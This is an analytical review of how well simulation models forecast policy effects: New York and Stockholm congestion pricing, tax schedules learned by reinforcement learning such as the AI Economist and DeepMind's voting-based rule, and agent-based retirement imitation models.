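A toll lowers a plan's score by the amount paid times the value of a dollar in points, which is 0.06 for Manhattan residents in the New York version. Suppose an agent has one plan by car and one by subway, with equal scores, and so drives half the time. A $9 toll takes 0.54 points off the car plan, and the chance of driving falls to 37 percent. If the agent pays $9 each way, the chance falls to 25 percent. Emptier roads then raise the score of driving and draw some people back, so the program has to repeat the day many times.

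Liang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-based Simulation Evaluation of CBD Tolling*, describe the end state as an equilibrium. The term is a little strong, since stable scores show only that agents have stopped finding better plans among those the program tried.

### MATSim-NYC and its errors

He, Zhou and colleagues (2020) built the New York version, described in *A validated multi-agent simulation test bed to evaluate congestion pricing policies*. They created 8.24 million artificial residents from 2016 data, gave them travel plans from a 2010–2011 survey, and added about 1.5 million people who travel in from outside the city. They simulated a 4 percent sample to save computing time, but one toll scenario still took about 15 hours on a desktop computer.

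The team calibrated the model by adjusting speeds and road capacities until the simulated traffic resembled that of 2016. With a 4 percent sample, traffic volumes were accurate only at 15 percent of the road capacity, rather than the roughly 4 percent that might be expected. The team then searched for further corrections for two kinds of road in six periods of the day. It validated the model against data from subway stations and from roads it had not used in the calibration.

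| Comparison with real data | Use | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Daily traffic on six East River crossings | Calibration | +1.8% |
| Speeds on freeways | Calibration | 7.2% |
| Speeds on other main roads | Calibration | 17.1% |
| Total riders at ten busy subway stations | Validation | +8% |
| Traffic on 42 road links, median | Validation | 29% |
| Traffic on 42 road links, average | Validation | 39.8% |

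The errors at individual stations were larger than the error in the subway total because they partly cancelled out. The simulation had 48 percent too many riders at Penn Station and 21 percent too few at Jackson Heights, and the average station was off by about 14 percent. He and colleagues reply that forecasts for single transport projects typically miss by 20 percent or more, so an error near that size is good for a model of a whole city. A model that gets the level of traffic wrong can also still predict the change correctly if the error is the same with and without the toll.

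Two other choices bear more directly on a toll, and both should make the simulated response too small. Agents from outside the city could not change their plans at all, so a simulated commuter from New Jersey would keep driving at any price. The survey showed no statistically significant effect of cost on the choices of residents outside Manhattan, so their published cost parameter is zero, though it is unclear how strongly those agents weighed the toll.

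### 127,000 car trips or 59,000

The Regional Plan Association, a planning group for the New York area, had already studied several tolls with the Balanced Transportation Analyzer, a large spreadsheet. The most expensive plan charged $9.18 at peak times and $3.06 at other times, both to enter and to leave the zone. The spreadsheet predicted 59,000 fewer car trips a day under this plan. MATSim-NYC predicted 127,000 fewer, and a larger drop with a $14 peak toll.

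Yet the charge raises $1.09 billion a year in both models. Since it removes twice as many car trips in one model as in the other, the models must also differ in how many trips there were to begin with or in which trips are charged.

He and his colleagues also estimated who would gain. People with at least one trip to or from the zone gained an average of $17.09 a day after paying the toll, although 37.3 percent of them lost. At the model's value of time, $29 an hour, that average equals 35 minutes a day, which is hard to believe. Citywide, the average gain was $10.66 with the lower toll and $10.55 with the higher one, and the team concluded that $14 each way was too much. The 11-cent difference is weak support for that conclusion, because the number of trips by a given means of transport varied by up to 3.6 percent when the team simulated the city four times without any toll.

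Liang and colleagues used the same test bed to simulate a plan closer to the real one, with a charge of $9 in the daytime, $7 in the evening and $5 overnight, paid once a day. Car trips across the city fell by 1.63 percent, or roughly 150,000 a day when scaled up from the sample. That is more than the 127,000 the earlier study found for a toll twice as high. The earlier figure covers only people who travel to or from the zone, but counting everyone would widen the gap, because other people drove more in the emptier off-peak hours. In both studies driving falls and public transport use rises, but the size of the effect does not look dependable.

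### The official forecast

The MTA made its forecasts with the New York Best Practice Model, which covers 28 counties in New York, New Jersey and Connecticut. This model also works out travel choices person by person, but it assigns car trips to roads in a single calculation for each part of the day. Queues do not build up behind bottlenecks in the model, so its drivers cannot leave earlier to avoid them.

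Federal approval of the charge was based on these forecasts. An environmental assessment compared seven versions with peak tolls of $9 to $23 and predicted 15.4 to 19.9 percent fewer vehicles a day. The MTA's *Central Business District (CBD) Tolling Program Reevaluation 2* (2024) gave new forecasts for the toll that took effect. These can be compared with the results in the MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) and the full-year totals in its *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026).

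| Measure | Forecast for the $9 toll | First-year result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering each day | −13.4% | −11% (over 73,000) |
| Vehicle-miles in the zone, riverside highways and crossings | −6.4% | −5.8% (to September) |
| Net revenue | $0.5 billion | Over $0.55 billion (preliminary) |

The MTA evaluated its own programme, but the results do not make its traffic forecast look good. Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In*, an outside assessment, calls the benefits robust though "perhaps a bit less than advertised".

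The 11 percent is partly an estimate because it depends on how much traffic there would have been without the toll. The MTA estimated this by adjusting October counts from 2022 and 2023, about 640,000 vehicles a day, for the season and for weekends. If traffic without the toll would have been 2.8 percent higher in 2025 than the MTA estimated, the forecast was exactly right. If it would have been 2.8 percent lower, the toll removed only about 8 percent of vehicles.

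Vehicle-miles are harder still to measure. The MTA's headline figure is a 7.1 percent drop, a larger fall than forecast, but it covers only the zone itself. The forecast also covered the riverside highways and the bridges and tunnels into the zone, and vehicle-miles in that larger area fell 5.8 percent. That figure is the average of two estimates from a traffic-data company, 3.2 percent and 8.4 percent, so the forecast lies well within the uncertainty.

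A month before the launch, Charles Komanoff, an analyst who has maintained the Balanced Transportation Analyzer for nearly two decades, listed measures of the charge's success in *Congestion Pricing Will Work and Here's How We'll Know* (2024), starting with toll revenue. The charge did well by that measure. Drivers and passengers paid about $700 million in the first year, about a quarter of it on taxi and Uber rides, and more than $550 million remained after operating costs. Revenue exceeded the forecast partly because traffic fell by 11 percent instead of the expected 13.4 percent, which left more vehicles to charge. But that difference amounts to only about 3 percent more vehicles, so there must be other causes, including the rounding of the forecast.

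### Trips and entries

The real figure of 73,000 can't be compared directly with the two earlier forecasts, 59,000 from the spreadsheet and 127,000 from the simulation, because the MTA counts vehicles entering and the forecasts are in car trips. The spreadsheet's closer number therefore doesn't show that its forecast was more accurate. A commuter who leaves the car at home makes two fewer trips, one in and one out, but is only one fewer vehicle entering.

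Private cars seem to account for nearly all of the drop in entries. Truck entries fell by only about 500 a day, and taxi and app-based rides in the zone rose by 1.4 percent. If each entry meant one trip in and one trip out, 73,000 fewer entries could mean as many as 146,000 fewer car trips, or somewhat fewer if many of the drivers were only passing through. The simulation looks closer to the observed result when both are measured in trips.

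The tolls were also very different. A simulated commuter who drove in and out at busy times paid $18.36, while a real one pays $9, less a credit of up to $3 for entering through a tunnel. The real figure also includes people from outside the city, who could not respond to the toll in the simulation. Because of these differences, the first year's results neither confirm nor refute the 127,000, though they make 59,000 look low for so high a toll. Running MATSim-NYC again with the real toll schedule would be a fair test, and anyone could do it because the team has published its code and data.

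The simulation's main advantage over the official model was that its agents could change their departure time, as real drivers did. On weekdays, the hour before the daytime toll begins at 5 a.m. was the only one in which more vehicles entered than before the charge, and entries fell most in the first and last two hours of the daytime period. Private cars bunched just outside the daytime toll hours, but trucks and taxis did not. Car trips in MATSim-NYC also fell most when the toll was highest, but its peak toll ran from 6 to 10 a.m. and from 2 to 8 p.m., so its results cannot be compared with the real ones hour by hour.

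### Traffic that was supposed to move elsewhere

The most contentious forecast was that drivers would avoid the toll by going around Manhattan, bringing traffic and exhaust fumes to poorer districts, especially in the Bronx. In June 2024 the MTA predicted that the $15 toll would increase traffic by 14 percent on the Robert F. Kennedy Bridge, 4 percent on the highway west of the George Washington Bridge and 2 percent on the Cross Bronx Expressway. It also expected longer delays on three highway corridors.

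| Road | Forecast for the $15 toll | Counts in spring 2025, with the $9 toll |
|---|---|---|
| Cross Bronx Expressway, whole day | +2% | −7.4% |
| Long Island Expressway near the Queens-Midtown Tunnel, morning peak hour | +8.5% | −3.3% |
| Approach to the George Washington Bridge, midday peak hour | +702 vehicles | −212 and −329 vehicles |
| FDR Drive, evening peak hour | +413 vehicles | +213 to +396 vehicles |

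Only the forecast for the FDR Drive came true, which makes sense because it is one of the free highways beside the zone. The average journey there in the affected hours grew by less than a minute, below the two and a half minutes at which the agencies had agreed to act. The MTA had predicted a four-minute delay on the Long Island Expressway, but the morning journey became 13 seconds shorter. Traffic fell by 7.1 percent on the Major Deegan Expressway, where the agencies count vehicles to supplement an air monitor near the Kennedy Bridge.

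The evidence is thin in places. Most of the counts lasted about two days, and the forecasts assumed a toll two-thirds higher than the one charged. Road works or other changes in traffic unrelated to the toll could easily move a single count by several percent. But the forecast errors are mostly in the same direction. The state and city had committed $100 million to air filters, parks, an asthma centre and other measures in the districts expected to suffer from extra traffic, and they are spending it whether or not that traffic arrives.

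Some of the official forecasts were too precise to check. The model predicted that the $15 toll would send 18 more passengers up one escalator at the Union Square subway station in the busiest hour, and the MTA made the escalator run faster. After tolling began, counters recorded 204 more passengers in the morning peak and 17 fewer in the evening. Subway trips into the zone were 9 percent higher than a year earlier, but they had been growing since the pandemic, and the forecast rise of about 1 or 2 percent is too small to separate from that trend.

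### Speeds and the missing comparison

In Tribeca Citizen's *ICYMI, Congestion pricing is back*, Komanoff also forecast that the $15 toll and better public transport would raise travel speeds in Manhattan by 15 to 16 percent by 2031. He called this nearly triple the immediate gain, which implies an immediate gain of a little over 5 percent. Between January and October 2025, average daytime speeds in the zone and on the riverside highways were 4.6 percent higher than a year earlier. His forecast, made with a spreadsheet that had no agents in it, was close to the measured increase.

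A comparison with the year before, however, cannot separate the toll's effect from those of other changes. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, used Google Maps data to compare the zone with the centres of American cities that had no toll. They estimated that the charge raised speeds in the zone by more than 10 percent in its first months. The MTA's weekday figures for January to March, which use another company's data, range from 3.5 to 8.6 percent.

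The two sources may differ because they weight roads differently. But if traffic in comparable cities was getting slower, New York's would probably have slowed too without the toll, and the comparison with 2024 understates the toll's effect. The estimate by Cook and colleagues accounts for such trends, so it is the better test of the spreadsheet's forecast, which was too low by that measure.

### Stockholm's audit

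Stockholm has a longer record. It tested a charge from January to July 2006 and made it permanent in August 2007. Drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor each time they crossed a line around the inner city, in either direction, up to 60 kronor a day. Traffic across the line fell by about a fifth.

Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts*, checked the predictions that planners had used. Eliasson had worked on the scheme himself, so the evaluation was not independent. The transport model predicted the fall in traffic at the bottlenecks, the rise in public transport use, the fall in driving in the centre and the effect on the surrounding roads well enough for planners to draw the right conclusions. It also did considerably better than experts who relied on their own judgement. Its one major failure was that it underestimated how much the queues would shrink.

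That model, like New York's, did not simulate queues. Suppose a bridge can carry 100 cars a minute and 110 arrive. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait six minutes. If a toll keeps away 11 of those 110 cars each minute, no queue forms. So cutting traffic by a tenth can remove the whole delay, whereas a model that uses average flows over several hours tends to show only a modest gain in speed.

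New York's crossings fit this account. Vehicle entries fell by 11 percent, but morning speeds on the bridges and tunnels into the zone rose by an average of 23 percent, and in the Holland Tunnel they rose from 10.8 to 16.2 miles an hour. MATSim models queues to capture this effect. He and colleagues published forecasts of trips, revenue and travellers' gains but none of speeds at the crossings, so the New York data cannot be used to test the simulation on the effect it should have predicted best.

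## Income taxes designed by learning algorithms

A simulation can forecast the effects of a rule that officials have already chosen, and it can also search for a rule by trying many versions on simulated people and keeping whichever scores best. In 2020 researchers at the software company Salesforce reported that an income tax found this way scored 16 percent higher than one set by the standard formula from economics. When paid participants played under a learned schedule, it did no better than the formula on the same measure. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later trained a rule for sharing money on models of real players, and new groups of people voted for it over most alternatives. Both rules come from small games, so they are weak evidence about the right rates for a country.

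### Equality and output

A tax that redistributes income makes incomes more equal but lowers the reward for work. Suppose four workers earn 10, 10, 10 and 70 coins, and a government takes half of all income and divides the revenue equally. The highest earner keeps less than two-thirds of each extra coin he earns, so he works less and earns 50. Total income falls from 100 to 80, and after the payout the workers have 15, 15, 15 and 35.

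Whether that is an improvement depends on the objective. The Salesforce team multiplied total income by a measure of equality, which is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one person has everything:

$$\text{equality} = 1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2N\sum_i x_i},$$

where *N* is the number of people and *x* is what each of them has. In the example, equality rises from 0.4 to 0.75, so the score rises from 40 to 60 although a fifth of the income has gone. A government that cared only about total income would choose no tax at all.

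### The Saez formula

*Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates* (Saez, 2001) calculates the best income tax rates from how strongly people respond to tax. It measures this response by the elasticity of income, the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1 percent more of each extra dollar.

Suppose the top rate applies to income above $200,000, the people who pay it earn $400,000 on average, and their elasticity is 0.25. The government considers raising the rate from 50 to 51 percent:

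1. If nobody reacted, the average top earner would pay 1 percent of $200,000, or $2,000 more.
2. But top earners now keep 49 cents of each extra dollar instead of 50, which is 2 percent less, so they earn 0.5 percent less, or $2,000.
3. The government loses about half of that $2,000 in tax, so it still gains about $1,000, and the old rate was too low to raise the most revenue.

At a rate of two-thirds, the gain and the loss are equal. One more point would cut what people keep by 3 percent and their income by $3,000, and two-thirds of $3,000 is the $2,000 that the rise would bring in. In general, if the government puts no value on an extra dollar in top earners' hands, and being richer or poorer does not itself change how much they work, the best top rate is

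$$\tau = \frac{1}{1 + a\,e},$$

where *e* is the elasticity and *a* is the average income of top earners divided by the amount by which it exceeds the threshold. Here *a* is 2, which is also about what Saez found in American wage data for 1992 and 1993. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.25, the best rate drops from 67 to 50 percent.

Saez's full formula gives a tax rate for every level of income. It uses the elasticity, the distribution of incomes, and the value the government puts on money for people above each level. The elasticity is the hardest of these to measure. The formula also treats the economy as a single period in which one person's decision to work less does not affect what anyone else earns.

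### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) simulates an economy without those two simplifications. Four workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, and use one unit of each to build a house. A house earns its builder 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 or 22.2 coins, depending on the worker's skill. Workers can also trade wood and stone through bids and asks. Every action requires effort. A worker's reward is the benefit from coins, which grows more slowly as coins accumulate, minus the effort.

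Each game lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. The program uses the seven income brackets of the 2018 American tax code, with one coin standing for $1,000, and shares the revenue equally at the end of each tax year. The workers are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. With no taxes and no instructions to specialise, the two least skilled workers learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled learned to buy materials and build.

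Another neural network, the planner, sets the tax rate for each bracket at the start of every tax year. It receives data on the workers' positions, resources and incomes, but not their skills or effort, and learns to raise the product of equality and total income.

Having both sides learn at once is unstable, because each change in the tax changes what the workers should do, and the reverse. Early in training, a planner that picks rates at random may take most of what an inexperienced worker earns. The worker then learns that effort does not pay and stops trying, and the planner learns from the behaviour of idle workers. Zheng and colleagues dealt with this in three ways:

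1. They trained the workers without taxes first.
2. They then introduced taxes under a ceiling, which rose from 10 to 100 percent over the first 54 million steps of a run of 400 million.
3. They rewarded the planner for keeping some randomness in its rates, so that neither side settled too early on one way of behaving.

In *The AI Economist*, a revised version of the study, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) also phased in the cost of effort. They found that the planner did not improve if it began to optimise too early.

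### The gain over Saez

| Study and size of economy | Objective | Gain over the Saez schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, four workers | Equality × total income | 16% |
| 2022, four workers | Equality × total income | 12% |
| 2022, ten workers | Equality × total income | 8.6% |
| 2022, four workers | Workers' welfare, weighted towards low incomes | 8% |
| 2022, ten workers | Workers' welfare, weighted towards low incomes | 2% |

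Compared with no tax, the 2020 planner raised equality by 47 percent and lowered total income by 11 percent.

In a simpler economy, where everyone decides once and nobody affects anyone else, the planner learned almost the same tax schedule as the Saez formula gives. This shows that the training method can find the best tax when it is already known from theory. In the larger game, the best tax is unknown, so the planner can only be compared with particular other tax schedules.

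In 2020 the team trained the planner directly on the score, whereas the Saez formula was designed for a slightly different objective. The 2022 comparison was fairer because the team searched for the elasticity that made the formula perform best. The planner's gain over Saez was smaller that time, although other details of the game had also changed. The ordinary American tax schedule often did better than Saez on equality times total income, especially with ten workers. In one of the six simulated worlds, the learned schedule's lead over the American one was not statistically significant.

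The search also showed why the formula performed poorly. A standard regression on the simulated incomes gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. In the simple top-rate formula with *a* equal to 2, those values imply rates of 36 and 14 percent. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to trade. When the second-highest bracket's rate rises, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone, their prices fall, and the poorest workers lose income although none of them earns enough to pay that rate. The same effect can occur in a real economy but is probably weaker, because few real markets depend on one buyer.

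The workers also learned to game the tax by alternating years of high and low income. Suppose the rate is 60 percent on the first 100 coins and 20 percent above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 120 in total, while one who earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays 60 + 20 = 80. The simulated workers did this under both the Saez and the learned schedules, which had ranges where the rate fell as income rose, but not under the American schedule, whose rates only rise. The learned schedule still scored best. This only partly answers Tesfatsion's question about gaming, because the workers could shift income between years but could not hide it.

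The best schedule also varied a lot from one simulated world to another. In four of them, water divided the map into a rich half and a poor half, and changing which workers started in the rich half changed the rates on high incomes. Zheng and colleagues see this as evidence that the method adapts, and they say the schedules are too complex to explain intuitively. The variation is also a reason for caution about applying the schedules to a real country, since details that look minor in the model can change them. The team says its results are not meant for real use.

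### Volunteers in the same game

The 2020 study also tested the taxes on people. The team recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and put them in groups of four. Each group played a five-minute game under each of four systems, in random order: no tax, the American schedule, the Saez schedule and a learned one. Players received $5 plus a bonus that depended on their after-tax coins and their effort, for an average total of $11.26 for about half an hour.

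The game differed from the simulation. The team removed trading because it could not find a usable trading interface. Only building counted as effort, and the cost of a house rose by half. People produced less than the simulated workers, so the team divided all the bracket limits by three. For the learned tax, the team picked one fixed schedule from several that had done well in simulation. It was nicknamed "Camelback" and had high rates on middle incomes.

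The main results come from two batches of games:

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Games kept, of those played | 51 of 57 | 60 of 68 |
| Objective | Equality × total income | Welfare, weighted towards those with least |
| Learned schedule against no tax | Significantly better | Significantly better |
| Learned schedule against the American and Saez schedules | About the same | Significantly better |

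The gain over Saez on equality times total income therefore did not carry over from the simulation. The missing market may be part of the reason, since some of the learned schedule's lead in the simulation came from encouraging trade. The schedule did win on the other objective, but the main results report each objective for only one batch, so neither batch confirms the other's result.

The statistics have weaknesses too. The team dropped every game with a total income below 1,000 coins, mainly to exclude players with connection problems. But taxes affect total income, so this filter could favour one schedule over another. The analysis of the first batch also counted each player separately, although the four players in a game share the same score. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

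Unlike the simulated workers, people also blocked one another's access to wood and stone, and some found ways to trap other players in corners. The 2022 version left out the human trial. In *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 review of the field, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues call the trial's results "somewhat equivocal". David Parkes, an economist and computer scientist, is an author of both the trial and the review.

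### A rule that players voted for

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) started from data on real people. In the paper's game, four players each receive coins every round and decide how many to put into a common fund. The game multiplies the fund by 1.6 and pays it back to the players under some rule. One player gets 10 coins a round and the others often get fewer.

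The rule for sharing the fund makes a large difference. Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while the other three have 2 each and put in everything. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins.

| Rule | Basis for sharing | Rich player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
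| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of allowance contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player gets back half of what he put in. In a first experiment with 756 people, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute more under this rule but the rich ones did not, so the fund stayed small. Under equal sharing, each coin a player contributes brings him back only 0.4, so contributions declined from round to round.

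The team looked for a better rule as follows:

1. It collected records of people playing under various rules.
2. It trained neural networks to predict each player's next contribution. These virtual players voted for whichever rule paid them more relative to their allowance.
3. It trained a planner to win the virtual players' votes.
4. It tried the planner's rule on new people, added their data to the records and repeated the process.

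The resulting rule pays people according to the fraction of their allowance they contribute, but gives almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. To test it, the team had new groups play ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival, then vote between the two. Each rule's chance of being used in the final rounds equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

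| Rival | Votes cast | Share for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on self-interested virtual players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

This is strict validation, because the voters had not supplied the data used to learn the rule. The virtual players had also identified the liberal egalitarian rule as the strongest rival in a family of possible rules, and the real votes confirmed this. When allowances were most unequal, that rival did as well as the learned rule, which got 47.4 percent of the votes.

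The fourth row is relevant to the AI Economist, whose workers also simply maximise their own reward. When the DeepMind team trained a planner on simulated players who did the same, it learned to pay the three poorer players and neglect the rich one. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, and everyone lost out. When all players had equal allowances, this rule did as well as the one trained on human data. Data on human behaviour therefore mattered most where incomes differed, which is the situation redistributive taxes are meant for.

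The referees in the last row were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They gave poorer players too little credit for contributing generously from a small allowance.

The vote is a limited measure of a good rule, because three of the four voters are the less well-off players, and a planner that only counts votes could learn to sacrifice the rich one. Doing so would not have helped the planner here, since the fund needed the rich player's coins, but Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a majority over a minority elsewhere.

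### Later learned rules

The virtual players learned from people playing under older rules, but the planner has to predict how people will behave under its new one. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox of the method and describe two responses. The first, called HCMD-zero, starts with a random rule, records people's votes, trains the next rule on those votes and repeats. After about seven rounds, its rule was more popular than strong human-designed rivals. The second trains the planner slowly against many batches of simulated players, who each adapt quickly to the current rule. The resulting rule also encouraged contributions from real players.

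*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), another DeepMind study, examines a shared resource that can run out. The planner hands out resources from a common pool, and players decide how much to return. The learned rule was more generous when the pool was full and temporarily gave less to people who kept too much. Real players earned more in total under this rule than under unrestricted payments or a rule that simply rewarded cooperation. The team then wrote a simpler rule that people could understand, which performed about as well and which players liked better. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the problem to networks, in which each player exchanges resources only with neighbours, and looks for simpler versions of the learned rule.

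Dizaji (2024) extended the AI Economist in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* by adding voting and several systems of government, and also built a similar world with agents that run on language models. The two kinds of agent responded somewhat differently to the systems of government, and Dizaji calls the findings exploratory. Other papers, including *LLM Economist* (2025) and *TaxAgent* (2025), use language models as the tax planner.

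TaxAI, another simulator, includes savings and taxes on income, wealth and consumption. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) lets its simulated government set a basic income as well as taxes, and examines when running two policies with the same random numbers makes comparing them more precise. The added precision is useful for small gains, such as the 2 percent with ten workers, which chance could easily obscure. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) models several groups instead of one population.

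### From a game to a national tax

Trials with paid volunteers can show that a rule fails, as the rule trained on self-interested players did, or that people understand a rule and prefer it to another. They cannot measure the elasticity of a country's taxpayers. In the house-building game, the response to tax depends partly on how much effort the designers assign to building a house, and they raised that figure by half for the human trial. A government would need to estimate the elasticity from its own tax records. The estimate matters because, in the Saez formula with *a* equal to 2, raising the elasticity from 0.25 to 1 cuts the best top rate from 67 to 33 percent.

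People also have more ways to respond to a real tax than any of these games allow. They can move abroad, retrain, work for cash or receive their pay in another form, and some of these responses take years. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly argues that the AI Economist's ranking of tax schedules depends on the chosen objective and on people having no responses beyond the modelled actions. A planner that tries billions of schedules may also find one that scores best only because of a flaw in the simulator.

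Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know their behaviour will train a rule may act differently to influence it. A wealthy taxpayer or an industry would have a lot to gain from doing so, far more than a volunteer who plays for half an hour.

Tacchetti and colleagues also object to the AI Economist's tax rates, which were above 50 percent at every income and as high as 80 percent on lower incomes. They doubt that voters would accept such a regressive tax. The objection is partly unfair because the government in the game pays all the revenue back in equal shares, so the least skilled workers receive more than they pay. But a high rate on low earnings would discourage poorer people from earning more, and a real government has to spend much of its revenue on things other than cash payments.

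*S$^2$-MAS* (2026) uses records from a real tax reform. In October 2018 China raised the monthly amount that wage earners can deduct before paying income tax from 3,500 to 5,000 yuan. The study simulates 1,060 urban households whose learned decision rules determine how much of the tax saving they spend and how much they keep as cash. It doesn't test whether households work more, and the government designed the tax without a learning algorithm. The researchers fixed the decision rules before scoring the outcomes, as a validation test requires, but they have not shown that the data used to develop the model excluded these households' records.

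## Pension reform and the decision to save or retire

A change in income tax reaches people within a year or two, but a pension reform can take decades to have its full effect. In 1999 Robert Axtell and Joshua Epstein built a model in which most people retire once enough of their friends have. After a cut in the retirement age, the model's agents took about as long to adjust as Americans had, but the American delay was already known, so this was not a forecast. The British government did forecast the effect of a reform, using surveys. It expected more than a quarter of workers to leave the workplace pensions their employers were about to enrol them in, and only about a tenth did. No agent-based forecast of a pension reform seems to have been checked in a similar way against what people later did.

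### Three designs and three choices

In a pay-as-you-go pension, today's workers pay today's pensioners. If there are three workers for each pensioner and each worker pays in 10 percent of the average wage, the pension is 30 percent of that wage. If people retire earlier and the ratio drops to two, either the pension falls to 20 percent or the contribution rises to 15 percent.

In a funded pension, each person's contributions are invested to pay for that person's own retirement. Notional accounts combine features of funded and pay-as-you-go pensions. The state records what each worker pays in and adds interest at a rate it sets, but spends the money on current pensioners. When the worker retires, the state divides the recorded balance by the number of years he can expect to live. With a balance of 200,000 euros and a life expectancy of 20 more years, he gets 10,000 euros a year. If he waits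 until he can expect to live about 18 more years, he gets more than 11,000, even without further contributions.

All three designs depend on who joins, how much they pay in and when they stop working.

### Records and imitators

Governments often forecast pensions with microsimulation, which applies the rules to many individual records. Such a model typically moves each record forward a year at a time and uses probabilities from past data to determine whether the person changes jobs, falls ill or retires. Those probabilities can depend on the person's age, pay and health, but normally not on whether a friend has retired.

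Suppose six colleagues sit in a row, each knows only the people next to them, and a new law lets them all retire. The person at the left end retires in the first year, and each of the others retires a year after at least half of the people they know have retired. One person therefore retires each year, and all six have retired by the sixth year. A microsimulation that gave each of them a one-in-six chance of retiring every year would also average about one retirement in the first year, but only about four in total by the sixth.

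Small changes can alter the outcome. If the others wait until 60 percent of the people they know have retired, nobody follows the first retiree, because only 50 percent of the second colleague's acquaintances ever retire. The first retiree also has no followers if all six know one another, because one person is then only a fifth of each colleague's acquaintances.

### Axtell and Epstein's model

In 1961 Congress lowered the earliest age for claiming Social Security, the American state pension, from 65 to 62. The most common retirement age took about three decades to drop to 62. Axtell and Epstein (1999), in *Coordination in Transient Social Networks*, suggest that the change was slow because people were copying one another.

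The program starts with 8,100 agents of three types, 100 at each age from 20 to 100. Agents die at a random age between 60 and 100, and a 20-year-old replaces each one.

| Type | Share in the base case | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 10% | Retires at the earliest age the law allows |
| Random | 5% | Once eligible, has a 50 percent chance of retiring each year |
| Imitator | 85% | Retires when at least half of the eligible people in its network have retired |

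An agent's network is a random list of 10 to 25 others that stays the same for life. Some agents know only people their own age, and others know people up to five years older or younger.

Axtell and Epstein derive the imitators' threshold from a simple game. Company is worth *w* to someone who is working and whose friends are too, and *r* to someone who is retired and whose friends are too. If a fraction *f* of the friends have retired, retiring pays *rf* and working pays *w*(1 − *f*), so the agent retires when

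$$rf \ge w(1-f), \quad\text{or}\quad f \ge \frac{w}{w+r}.$$

The threshold is one-half if the two kinds of company are worth the same, and one-third if the company of retired people is worth twice as much as the other kind.

In the first runs, the earliest retirement age was 65. With 15 or 20 percent rational agents (the paper gives both figures), nearly everyone eligible had retired within six periods. With 5 percent, the retired share fluctuated for a long time before everyone settled on retiring at 65. Axtell and Epstein then varied one setting at a time and ran each version 50 times.

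| Change | Time until everyone retires at 65 |
|---|---|
| More rational agents | Shorter |
| More random agents | Shorter |
| Thresholds differ more, with the same average | Shorter, because agents with low thresholds go first |
| Larger networks | Much longer |
| Friends from a wider range of ages | Shorter, because more of them are old enough to have retired |

To imitate the reform, the simulation made retirement compulsory at 70, let the habit of retiring at 65 form, and then lowered the earliest retirement age to 62. With 5 percent rational agents, the new habit took 20 to 30 periods to form. Over many runs, it took about 35 periods when 1 to 4 percent of the agents were rational, and less time when the percentage was higher.

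The rule for imitators shows why the shift can be slow. Just after the change, a 64-year-old imitator might have friends spread evenly over the ages 63 to 65. All of them are eligible, but only the 65-year-olds, a third of the group, have retired, so he keeps working. If his friends are spread evenly from 59 to 69 instead, those aged 62 to 69 are eligible, and five of those eight ages have already retired, so he retires too. Axtell and Epstein expect a wider age range to slow the response to a reform, but this example and their own runs for the age of 65 suggest the opposite.

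They also split the population into two groups, one with 10 percent rational agents and one with none. Having a tenth of each agent's network in the other group was enough for the second group to adopt the same habit as the first.

### Judging the match

If the model is right, the first few years of a pension reform do not show its full effect, because few people respond at first and the rest follow only when enough of their friends have. A campaign that reached a small, well-connected minority would speed up the response.

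The evidence for the model is thin. Axtell and Epstein knew the length of the real delay when they ran it. Their simulated times range from a handful of periods to well over a thousand depending on the settings, and they had no separate data on what share of Americans responded at once or on who knew whom. Choosing a share of 1 to 4 percent to match 35 years is therefore calibration. The target is also imprecise, because they give the delay as nearly three decades in one place and around 35 years in another, and the data they plot cover only 1960, 1970 and 1995–96. They claim only that the model replicates the slow adjustment "at least qualitatively".

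The agents have no wages, savings, illnesses or company pensions. The model assumes that retiring at 62 is rational, although an American who claims early gets a smaller monthly pension for life. All the agents end up retiring at the new age, whereas many American men in the 1990s still worked past 62. Axtell and Epstein accept that other explanations are possible. Economists had already fitted the retirement data with models of people who plan their whole lives ahead. The objection to those models is that real people are bad at such planning.

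The shape of the network adds another uncertainty, because records of who retired when do not show which kind of network people have. Axtell (2000), in *Effects of Interaction Topology and Activation Regime in Several Multi-Agent Systems*, ran a retirement model on random networks, regular grids and "small-world" networks, which fall between the two, and found important differences in the results.

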